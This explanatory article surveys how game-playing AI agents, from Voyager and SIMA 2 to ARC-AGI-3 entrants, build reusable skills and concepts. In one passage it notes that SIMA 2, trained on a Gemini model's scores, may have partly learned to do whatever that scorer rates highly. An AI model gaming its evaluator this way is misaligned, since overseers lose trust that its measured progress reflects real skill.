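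Pan learns from video with the relabelling method that Andrychowicz and colleagues used for robot arms. If a player builds a tower, a frame of the finished tower becomes the goal for the frames before it. From these pairs of frames and goals, the model learns a value function, roughly the probability that the player will reach the goal frame, and learns to predict the next frame for a player pursuing that goal. Neither requires recorded actions. The model then learns which controls to use from a smaller set of recordings that include actions.

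Pantograph reports that Pan can fight monsters, look for particular objects and build structures, and that it had not seen the test goals before it was tested on them. These goals include extending a stone wall, getting out of the snow, and harvesting and replanting a crop. A company founder who gives his name as Alex in an online discussion says the model trained on about 500,000 hours of video, some 200 times as much as Dreamer 4. He contrasts it with Dreamer, which needs a hand-written reward function for each task.

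All this evidence comes from the company. Alex says the team made its test environments after training, while looking for interesting things the model could do. Training could not have targeted those tests, but people looking for interesting behaviour tend to find successes. Alex concedes that Pan is much less consistent than the ordinary programs that control game characters.

It is also unclear how new the goals were. 500,000 hours of Minecraft must include many walls and towers, and training could use any of those frames as a goal. The test picture may therefore be, at most, a new combination of familiar things. Still, this kind of training pushes the model to connect anything visible to its goal input, including things no designer would have thought to write a reward for.

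Pictures are an awkward way to state some goals. A frame of a finished wall also shows the sky, the ground and the tool in the player's hand, and nothing marks the wall as the goal. An agent could score well by matching the rest of the scene. A single frame also can't express "build any wall you like" or "never go into the cave". Pan does not yet understand language, though Alex says the company plans to add language to larger models.

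## How do agents driven by a language model build up reusable skills?

Dreamer 4 and Pan keep almost everything they learn in their network weights, where it is hard to inspect or change one piece at a time. An agent can also store what it learns as computer programs. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an early agent of this kind, which explored Minecraft by running JavaScript programs that the language model GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4's weights never changed, so anything Voyager learned had to go into its prompts or its stored programs.

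### How Voyager adds a skill

Voyager does not see the screen. Its programs use Mineflayer, an open-source set of commands for controlling Minecraft characters, and GPT-4 receives the state of the game as text. This text lists what the player is carrying, which blocks and animals are nearby, and the player's health and position. Voyager then repeats five steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as "Craft 1 furnace". Its prompt includes the current state, the tasks completed and failed so far, and an instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible without attempting anything too hard.
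2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. Its prompt also contains the five stored programs that seem most relevant.
3. The program runs, and GPT-4 revises it using any error messages and progress reports. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", learned from the error that no such item exists, and switched to a wooden axe.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges from the new state whether the task is complete, and suggests a correction if it isn't. After four failed rounds, Voyager tries a different task.
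5. If the task is complete, the program enters the library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of it, and Voyager uses an embedding of that description to find the program later.

The search worked well. In a test on 309 samples, the right program was among the top five results 96.5% of the time.

The fourth step limits which goals Voyager can set itself. The version of GPT-4 it used accepted only text, so Voyager could not check whether a wall was straight or a torch was in the right place. The prompt therefore rules out building, placing, planting and trading tasks. Voyager could observe little of a house's shape, and it built one only when people watched and gave it feedback.

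### One skill inside another

Voyager's craftFurnace program makes a furnace from eight blocks of cobblestone. Suppose GPT-4's first attempt starts with only six. The game reports that two are missing, GPT-4 adds a step to mine more, and the second attempt works. The checker finds a furnace among the player's items, and Voyager adds the program to its library to reuse later.

Later, Voyager has to smelt five pieces of raw iron. The program it stored for this task first checks whether the player has a furnace, and calls craftFurnace if not. It then finds an empty space beside the player, places the furnace there and smelts the iron with coal. GPT-4 did not have to work out again how to make a furnace. Voyager's fishing program calls craftFishingRod in the same way.

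The three tests for a concept are much easier to apply to a program than to a neural network. Anyone can read craftFurnace, change it to see what breaks, and search the library for other programs that call it. But craftFurnace is a procedure more than a concept. The distinctions it relies on, such as that between stone and raw iron, mostly come from Mineflayer's names for blocks and items.

The stored programs are also less general than they could be. GPT-4 is prompted to write generic, reusable functions, yet the smelting program handles exactly five pieces of iron, and another program mines exactly ten blocks of deepslate. Worse, the printed version of craftWoodenPlanks searches the player's items for a log and mines one if there is none, but doesn't search again afterward, so it tries to craft planks of an undefined type. The program should work if the player already has a log, which is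 presumably how it passed the check. Programs entered the library after a single success, which is weak evidence that they will work in other situations.

### What the library added

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. To test it on new tasks, Wang, Xie and colleagues emptied the player's inventory, moved it to a fresh world and asked for four items. Each agent had three attempts per item and up to 50 rounds per attempt. This table gives the average number of rounds, with the number of successful attempts in brackets:

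| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | – (0) | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without its library, so the library mostly reduced the number of rounds it needed, by a fifth to a half. The library helped AutoGPT, another agent built on GPT-4, more, raising its successes from zero to four. The numbers are small, and the tasks were fairly close to what Voyager had done before. In one of its three exploration runs, for instance, it had already obtained gold ingots and a diamond sword.

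The researchers also tested Voyager with parts removed. Without the library, it tended to stall in the later stages. When they replaced GPT-4's proposed tasks with random choices from a list of 101 items, Voyager found 93% fewer items, because many tasks came up before it had the means to do them. Without the self-check, it found 73% fewer. A library of programs that build on one another can grow only if the tasks come in a workable order and the agent can tell when it has finished one, and Voyager relied on GPT-4 for both.

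### When an inherited library helps

Odyssey, a later Minecraft agent, started with 40 basic and 183 compound skills, some of which came from Voyager. Skill libraries have also spread well beyond Minecraft. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) traces them from Voyager to web and software agents in 2025, and then to packages of skills that people can share. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes their use in robotics and points out that a library can outlast the agent that built it.

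An agent's success rate can rise because it gets more attempts or more time, which makes it easy to overestimate what a library contributes. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with language models that write programs for simulated robots. Each model worked through a series of tasks twice, once inheriting a library of code and written memories from its earlier tasks and once starting each task with nothing. It had the same amount of time in both cases, and a separate judge tested the final programs from starting positions the model had never seen.

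| Success rate without a library | Average gain from the library |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | 0.9 points |
| 30% to 80% | 12.0 points |
| Below 30% | 3.0 points |

Models that did very well had little left to gain, and those that did very badly rarely reused the skills they had saved. For models in between, a single saved skill could decide whether a program worked. One such model, Kimi-k3, had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library of saved skills, its program lowered the gripper at the wrong angle and failed all ten tests. With the library, its program passed all ten by calling a skill from an earlier banana task that finds the banana's long axis and pinches across it. The model had reused the distinction between a banana's long and short axes for a new goal, although both goals involved picking up a banana.

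Grasping and control routines generally carried over to new tasks and even to a different simulator, but solutions to specific tasks did not. Mistakes also carried over. On the hardest family of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with its own library and 60.6% with one built by another model. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) also found large differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o accumulated many narrow skills that it rarely reused.

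Some robot systems are stricter than Voyager about what they store. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, ASPIRE saves a fix only after a fresh agent has reproduced its success on the original task. This should catch lucky successes, but not necessarily programs that work only on that task. LRLL addresses that problem more directly by periodically turning recurring code into new general functions.

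*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) adds that researchers cannot estimate the value of a skill library by adding up the effects of its individual skills. It also separates tests of a finished library from tests of a way of building one. Voyager's fresh-world test measured a finished library, while its exploration experiments tested a way of building one, so the library may have been important during exploration even though the gain in the fresh world was modest.

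### SIMA 2 learns from the screen

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, learns by changing its weights. Its training, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small language model that also accepts images. The team trained this model to imitate recordings of people following written instructions in 3D games. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to some of the recordings. The team then trained SIMA 2 further with reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check. SIMA 2 receives only the screen image and acts through key presses and mouse movements.

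SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports that SIMA 2 completed 65% of the test tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for its predecessor, SIMA 1, and 71% for people who had experience with the games.

The team kept two games out of training: Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game. In each, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. For comparison, the team tested people who had played other video games but not these. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team warns against reading too much into this comparison, because people often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

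Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to complete most tasks in the training games. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of them and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The gameplay training that produced SIMA 2 also lowered the original model's score by about 15% on a mathematics test and about 20% on a science test.

SIMA 2 seems to carry some concepts from one game to another. When asked to find a campfire in ASKA, SIMA 1 struggled, although it had come across campfires in other games. SIMA 2 noticed one in the distance, walked to it and reported finding it. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), gives a similar example of the agent applying its concept of "mining" from one game to "harvesting" in another. These are individual examples, and the team did not check whether the agent uses the same internal distinction in both games. SIMA 2's concept of a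 campfire may also come more from Gemini's earlier training than from the games.

SIMA 2 can also improve at a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, it succeeded at fewer than a quarter at first and eventually at all of them. Its average score passed that of experienced players, and it learned to do new things, such as putting out a campfire.

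The model that measured this improvement also provided the training signal, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly, although the team adjusted the scoring to match human preferences. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, where Gemini also chose the practice tasks. When people then guided the trained agent through the game with instructions, it got much further than before, building a shelter within an hour.

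In a third experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes created by Genie 3, a model that generates playable worlds. Its scores also rose on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. Practice on one set of goals helped with another, though nearly all of these tasks were to find something and walk to it.

### Four agents and a dragon

The team of language-model agents that finished Minecraft in October 2026 wrote programs, as Voyager had. Faldor and colleagues ran four copies of a general coding agent on Gemini 4 Argon and gave them the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. The agents had Mineflayer but no skill library, game strategy or assigned roles. They wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

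The agents kept what they learned outside the model's weights, in program memory and in written notes. Functions and data in the memory of the program that controlled each character could survive from one program to the next. The agents kept 146 such items, including 42 helper functions. Some of the notes were private and others were shared. An agent had to write down anything it would need later because its context, the text it can currently see, was shortened whenever it grew too long.

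Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with this fix appears in 655 programs, and all four agents used it. Another helper, a counter that stops leftover code after a program times out, appears in 1,519 programs, more than half of the total. Others counted items or kept a character afloat in water. Like the control routines in SEAR, these helpers are useful for almost any goal.

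The notes recorded where to find chests, portals and dangers, along with lessons from failures. Some of these lessons came from the fight with the dragon, which took nearly 14 hours. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer, including a number for its current phase of behaviour. They then wrote rules such as approaching it only while it was perched. The agents had not needed this distinction before the fight, and a written rule was enough for them to use it in their plans without any training. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that crystals on top of ten pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The dragon died 39 minutes after the team destroyed the last crystal.

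Faldor and colleagues list several limits on this result:

- Mineflayer tells the agents exactly what is around them, including blocks hidden behind rock, and plans their walking routes. Playing from the screen, as SIMA 2 does, is much harder.
- On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player.
- Gemini 4 Argon already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training.
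- The agents made many mistakes, and 22% of their programs ended in an error.
- This was a single run, so it cannot show how reliably the agents would succeed.

The run also had only one final goal, so the agents reused what they learned only in later steps toward that goal, in the same world. A new team with a different goal in another world could still use the crafting fix and perhaps the rules about the dragon, but not the coordinates.

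### Weights, programs and notes

What a new goal can draw on depends partly on where an agent keeps what it has learned.

| Where | Examples | What a new goal can use | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | SIMA 2 | Ways of recognising things on the screen and controlling a character | Changes require training and can damage other abilities |
| Programs | Voyager, SEAR, the Gemini 4 team | Exact procedures that new programs can call | They can use only what the programming interface provides, and may be too narrow |
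| Written notes | SEAR, the Gemini 4 team | Facts, locations, rules and warnings | They help only if the agent reads and applies them, and errors spread |

Suppose someone asks each agent to put out a burning house. Voyager's library has a program for filling a bucket with water, so GPT-4 would only have to write the steps to find the fire and pour the water. This would work only if Mineflayer reports where the fire is. SIMA 2 could recognise the flames on the screen without a special command, but would probably need to have practised with a bucket or something similar. The Gemini 4 team's notes might contain the location of the nearest lake, which would save a search but not help an agent that can't use a bucket.

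Weights, programs and notes can also lack information that a later goal needs. Training may never have required SIMA 2 to tell two kinds of flower apart. A program that returns only the number of flowers discards their colours, and an agent that leaves the colours out of its notes may lose them when its context is shortened. Programs and notes are usually easier to fix than weights, because the agent can look again and add a line. If the weights don't distinguish the two kinds of flower, the agent needs more training.

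Another advantage of programs and notes is that other agents can use them, as AutoGPT did with Voyager's library. The other agent can even run on a different model, since GPT-5.6-sol did better with another model's library than with its own. But the agent has to understand what it reads, so a note about approaching the dragon only while it is perched won't help an agent that doesn't know what "perched" means.

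## Do language-model agents learn new concepts or use ones they got from text?

The Gemini 4 agents could use a note about a perched dragon because their model had learned the word "perched" from text. It had also learned a great deal about Minecraft, since wikis and tutorials cover nearly everything in the game. *Plancraft* (2024), a set of Minecraft crafting tasks for language models, treats this as an advantage because it lets researchers test how well a model uses written knowledge. But it also makes it much harder to tell whether an agent formed a concept by playing.

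*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) tested how well a language model could give Minecraft recipes before playing the game. The researchers gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, two examples and asked it for the recipes of 391 items. Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of the items and also got the quantities right for 55%. Newer models would presumably do better. So when Voyager makes a furnace from eight blocks of cobblestone, we can't tell whether it learned the recipe in the game or from its training text.

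### Making recall less useful

Researchers can change a game so that remembered text helps less. In Minecraft, the main options would look like this:

- Invent a different game altogether, so that nobody has written about its rules or its goal.
- Rename things, so that a furnace becomes a "dorb" and the command for mining becomes "action c".
- Alter the recipes or the physics, so that a pickaxe needs sand instead of sticks, or loose gravel drifts upward.
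- Contradict common knowledge, so that water lights torches and lava puts them out.

The first two leave the agent with little to remember, and the last two make some of its memories wrong. The torches are the hardest case because both the agent's knowledge of the game and its knowledge of the ordinary world mislead it.

None of these changes removes everything that text supplies. An agent that discovers that two dorbs and a stick make a tool has learned a new fact, but it may have understood it using the concept of a recipe, which it already had. AdA's hidden rules raised the same problem, since their form was familiar from training. A strict test of new concepts needs a rule that is hard to state in terms the model already has.

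### Changed recipes and lettered materials

Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, altered Minecraft's crafting rules, so that some items no longer needed their usual ingredients and others needed new ones. They also replaced the names of actions, such as gatherWoodLog, with letters. Their agent, ADAM, had to find out what each action did by experiment:

1. It starts a game holding every kind of item it has found so far, performs the action, and records which items appear and disappear. It repeats this several times.
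2. A language model guesses which items the action needed.
3. ADAM tries the action again with one of those items missing. If the product still appears, the missing item was unnecessary.

Suppose the model predicts that making planks requires a log and a crafting table. If ADAM can make planks without the table but not without the log, it records that planks depend only on logs. It gradually builds a chart of which items are needed to make which others, and its planner can use this chart to obtain any item on it.

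In the altered game, ADAM still reached diamonds, while the other agents got no further than raw iron within the step limit. ADAM reached raw iron 4.6 times as fast as the best of them. This is good evidence that an agent can learn recipes that contradict what people have written, but weaker evidence that it can learn new concepts, because the items kept their ordinary names and Yu and Lu had built the idea of a required item into the method. ADAM could also start a game with whatever items it needed for an experiment, which a normal player would have to gather first.

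*IDEA* (2024) removes meaningful names from the materials as well. In one of its puzzles, a reactor combines materials labelled only with letters, and the agent has to produce one called CCADD. In an example from the paper, the agent first hypothesized that materials combine in alphabetical order into strings of unique letters. This was inconsistent with the requested name, which repeats two letters and puts C before A. The agent had apparently relied on a familiar fact about letters that was irrelevant to the puzzle.

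In Little Alchemy 2, by contrast, names keep their usual meanings. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover others. The combinations are inspired by the real world, so fire and water make steam (*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, 2024). In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared four models from 2024 with 29,493 human players on this game, where only about 1.3% of the possible combinations produce anything.

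| Player | Elements found in 500 attempts, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

A player who knows what the words mean can guess many of the answers, so o1's score is weak evidence of whether it learned anything new. Researchers could separate prior knowledge from new learning by giving the elements meaningless names while keeping the same combinations.

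Pan and colleagues also looked inside the larger Llama model for a quantity they call empowerment, which measures how many further discoveries an element is likely to lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. They found a feature late in the network that was moderately correlated with empowerment. When they switched it off, the model's choices depended on empowerment even less than before. An investigator could therefore read this distinction from the network and show that it affected the model's actions, which meets two of the three tests for a concept. The model probably learned the distinction mostly from text, since playing the game did not change its weights.

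All these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models have been given a harder test, in which they have to work out the goal as well as the rules.

### What a player sees in ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests and competitions, released 135 invented games, described in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned earlier.

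The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", but they assumed what they call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and symmetries, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They also compared the games with one another, and considered two too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

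The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful human needs $h_l$ actions for level $l$ and the agent needs $a_l$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

so an agent that takes ten times as many actions gets 1%. A level the agent doesn't finish scores 0. Later levels count for more, and for a game with five levels the total is

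$$E = \frac{S_1 + 2S_2 + 3S_3 + 4S_4 + 5S_5}{15}.$$

If an agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on level 2, and never finishes level 4, its score is $(1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3)/15 = 30\%$. The full formula also gives a small bonus for beating the baseline on a level, but this can't make up for unfinished levels.

The Foundation says humans can solve all the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the designers considered keeping a game if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person might not be able to finish all 135.

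### From below 1% to 100%

No model scored above 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a nearly perfect score. The table adds July figures from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and December figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
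|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. A provider's setup can also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories to fit in its context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with both settings on. No leading model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Much of the earlier difficulty was evidently in retaining what the model had worked out, and a model can't reuse a distinction for a new goal if it loses that distinction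 between levels.

In games with unfamiliar rules and no stated goal, GPT-6 Astra with its provider's setup took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore needed less experience than people did, and could hardly have succeeded by trying keys at random.

### Mistaking a new game for Breakout

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which scored below 1% in the spring. Both models repeatedly mistook the invented games for famous ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Such mistakes wasted many moves because the model then tested rules that existed only in the other game.

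An agent could also complete a level using a wrong concept, then carry that concept into the next level. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, invented a shorthand in its notes on a game with coloured parts that change length and rotate. In this shorthand, "9−" stood for one of the controls, together with the coordinates to click. It then wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate setup where it could run code, it built a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for patrols that move, and one to check its predictions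 against what happened.

Zeng and colleagues turned this approach into a fixed procedure called Schema. The model decides what the objects are and which of their properties matter, writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against its past moves, and then uses it to plan. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the 25 public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the team used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and designers can study them beforehand, so a procedure may fit those games without working as well on others. The Foundation saw this risk in earlier tests, where a specially built setup raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

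### Did the models learn anything new?

In these results, the models may be recombining concepts that people had already written down. Lengths, rotation, patrols and mazes are all familiar ideas, and Astra found which of them applied. The designers restricted the games to core knowledge, so familiar ideas are guaranteed to be enough. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the same restriction for the Foundation's previous benchmark, a set of static puzzles called ARC-AGI-2.

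In April, when no model had scored 1%, the Foundation's technical report argued that, unlike a person's, a model's ability to reason is tied to what it knows. A model has since learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, which counts against the strong form of this claim. A weaker form could still be true, because the new games were made from familiar basic ingredients.

Text may not be the only source of those concepts. The Foundation suspects that leading models had trained on many puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although its prompt didn't mention the numbering. If a lab trained a model on thousands of invented games, the model could have learned concepts there that it reused in ARC-AGI-3. That would be a success for training on many goals, though it would leave less for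 the model to learn during the test. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. At least some of the concepts those puzzles need therefore seem to be learnable without training on large amounts of text.

On the other reading, learning a concept means using a broad vocabulary to define new terms and programs. A person learns what a mortgage is from ideas such as house, loan and debt, and we count that as learning a concept, not merely recombining old ones. Once Astra has defined "9−", it can use the term in a plan without working out again what the control does. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people can't learn fundamentally new concepts either, so the first reading may set a standard that no learner meets.

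The second reading better fits the meaning of "concept" used here, which depends on what a distinction does, not on where its parts came from. By that standard, a term that Astra defines on one level and uses for a different target on the next is at least a good candidate for a concept. But this reading can make learning look too easy. A programming language can express an enormous range of rules, but an agent may not find the right one within a few hundred moves. Even if it does, it may not keep the concept when it starts another game.

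### Two experiments that could settle more of it

The first test would compare hidden rules that have everyday names, such as "the block moves as if in a mirror", with rules that don't, such as one under which a block moves only if the number of red cells has changed since the last click. The second rule takes about as short a program as the first, but no common word describes it. Models and people will probably both need more moves to discover it, but the later levels are more informative. If the model has to work out the rule again on every level, it is probably still assembling old concepts each time. If later levels take no more moves than they do with the mirror rule, the model is using the nameless rule as a unit, much as it would use a word it had read.

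The second experiment would test whether a concept formed in one game helps in another. ARC-AGI-3 is poorly suited to this because its designers avoided games whose solutions overlap, and Astra wrote new tools for each game. Researchers would need pairs of games that share an invented rule but differ in their colours, layouts and goals. One copy of the agent would play the second game with its notes from the first, another would have notes from an unrelated game, and a third would have none. If only the first copy needed fewer moves than the copy without notes, it would have carried over something specific to the shared rule. If both copies with notes needed fewer moves, that would suggest they had carried over a general habit, such as trying every key once.

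*Connect the Dots* (2026) uses an alchemy game that could help test whether agents learn concepts. The recipes are hidden, and the agent has a limited number of rounds to make a target element. It is told that what it discovers may help with similar tasks later. If the next task has the same recipes, the agent can succeed by remembering them. A test of concepts would have to change the recipes but keep the principle behind them, for example that two elements combine only if the agent used neither of them in the previous round. An agent that had grasped this principle could avoid many failed combinations from the start, even though every recipe in its notes would be out of date.

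## Can an agent set its own goals and add concepts it lacks?

The designers of the ARC-AGI-3 games chose the goals but hid them from the player. Researchers call an agent that sets its own goals autotelic. Such an agent needs a source of possible goals, a rule for choosing among them and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. All three usually depend on distinctions the agent already makes, so it could keep setting itself new goals without acquiring a new concept. Some recent systems have a separate mechanism for adding concepts.

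### Choosing goals by learning progress

Suppose the fetching robot keeps a record of how often it succeeds at each of its possible goals. Its learning progress on a goal $g$ is the change in its success rate:

$$LP(g) = |p_{\text{recent}}(g) - p_{\text{earlier}}(g)|.$$

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a mug from the table | 98% | 98% | 0 |
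| Get a ball from under the sofa | 20% | 45% | 0.25 |
| Lift the sofa | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Guess how a coin will land | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A robot that chooses goals in proportion to learning progress will practise with the ball until it stops improving. It will also return to a goal it has started to forget, because the formula uses the size of the change, whether up or down. If the robot simply preferred goals with a success rate near 50%, it would waste time on the coin. XLand's task filter also avoided tasks that were too easy or too hard, but it used thresholds on the agent's score.

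However, the estimates are noisy. With ten attempts in each period, luck alone would change the coin's success rate by nearly 0.2 on average. Learning progress also can't show whether a goal is worth learning. For example, an agent could keep learning to kick a ball into a goal at slightly different positions (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, *OMNI-EPIC*, 2024). An earlier system, *OMNI* (2023), used a language model to identify interesting tasks, which worked better than using learning progress alone or choosing tasks at random.

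### New goals from old sentences

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, an agent that makes up goals by recombining sentences it has received. It acts in a small two-dimensional world with three objects at a time, such as a lion, a tree and a lamp. It can move, grasp objects, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water, but plants grow only with water.

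At the end of each episode, a program acting as a caregiver describes what this agent has achieved, for example "grasp red lion". The agent receives no instructions or rewards. It uses the descriptions to train its own reward function, which judges whether a scene satisfies a sentence.

To invent a goal, the agent looks for two sentences that differ by one word and treats those words as interchangeable. After finding "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can swap "grasp" for "grow" and turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". The same rule produces impossible goals like "grow red lamp", and only 45% of the imagined goals were achievable. The agent chose at random among imagined goals and ones it had heard, without using learning progress.

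The caregiver described growing animals but never growing plants. Before the agent began to imagine goals, it treated plants like animals and brought them food or water equally often. Later, it set itself goals such as "grow green tree". Its reward function had learned from animals what growing looks like and gave a reward only when the plant grew, so the agent gradually switched to water. It had learned a fact about plants that nobody had told it, although the goal was a new combination of familiar words.

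On held-out goals, the average success rate was 76% with imagined goals and 51% without them. Of the 64 held-out goals, 44 involved growing plants, so these goals probably account for most of the difference. The result also depended on the policy network, which applied the same weights to each object separately, making it easy to transfer a skill from one object to another. When Colas and colleagues replaced it with a network that took in the whole scene at once, success fell to 15% and imagining goals no longer helped.

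The agent could only recombine words it knew, so it could not produce the word "flower", which the caregiver never used. It also failed when the researchers asked it for flowers, although its observations marked them as a separate type of object. At best, the agent had a distinction that it did not use and could not connect to the new word. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) adds that IMAGINE learned only simplified sentences that follow fixed patterns.

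### Writing new tasks in code

OMNI-EPIC has a much larger source of goals because language models write its tasks as computer programs. It repeats five steps:

1. A language model reads descriptions of similar tasks from an archive, including tasks that earlier agents failed, and proposes a new one.
2. A language model writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code produces an error, the model can revise it up to five times.
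3. A language model compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. DreamerV3 trains an agent on the task, starting from the network that learned the most similar earlier task.
5. Separate code checks whether the agent has succeeded. If not, the language model revises the task, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward. After several failed versions, the task enters the archive as a failure.

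In one run with a simulated robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6. They had learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so a language model proposed a bridge with both. The agent that had trained on moving segments then learned to cross it. After another agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing. The counts of learned and failed tasks are approximate because people agreed with the automatic success check only 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants.

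A reward written in code can depend on anything the simulator can compute, including the order of events, which XLand's goals could not express. OMNI-EPIC's open-ended stream of goals comes close to what Sigaud and colleagues call a second-order problem, where new goal spaces keep appearing. But OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for each task, so no agent has to represent more than one goal. Faldor and colleagues say they provide no evidence that these agents generalise across tasks.

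Later systems developed different parts of this loop. In 2025, SIMA 2 trained one agent on tasks that Gemini set and scored. The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a 2025 project by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, kept an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The agents raised their success rate on a set of software problems from 20% to 50%, but people had chosen those problems as the goal.

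### Thirty hours without a task

In October 2026, MIT researchers reported an experiment in which they put copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.7, which they called Eko, on a simulated desert island. They gave the agents no task, so the agents chose all their own goals. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), one agent tried to see how high it could throw a block. Another found that it could make new blocks by dropping a large rock, and used them to draw hearts, its name and constellations. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) reports that others built temples.

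The researchers then tested whether this play had been useful. According to a Ukrainian news report by Syzov (2026), 13 agents spent 30 hours on the island before receiving tasks such as carrying as many objects as possible to its highest rock. They usually beat identical agents that had never been on the island. Six of the 13 had also discovered that a block flies further if the agent lets go of it while jumping, an effect the researchers had not planned.

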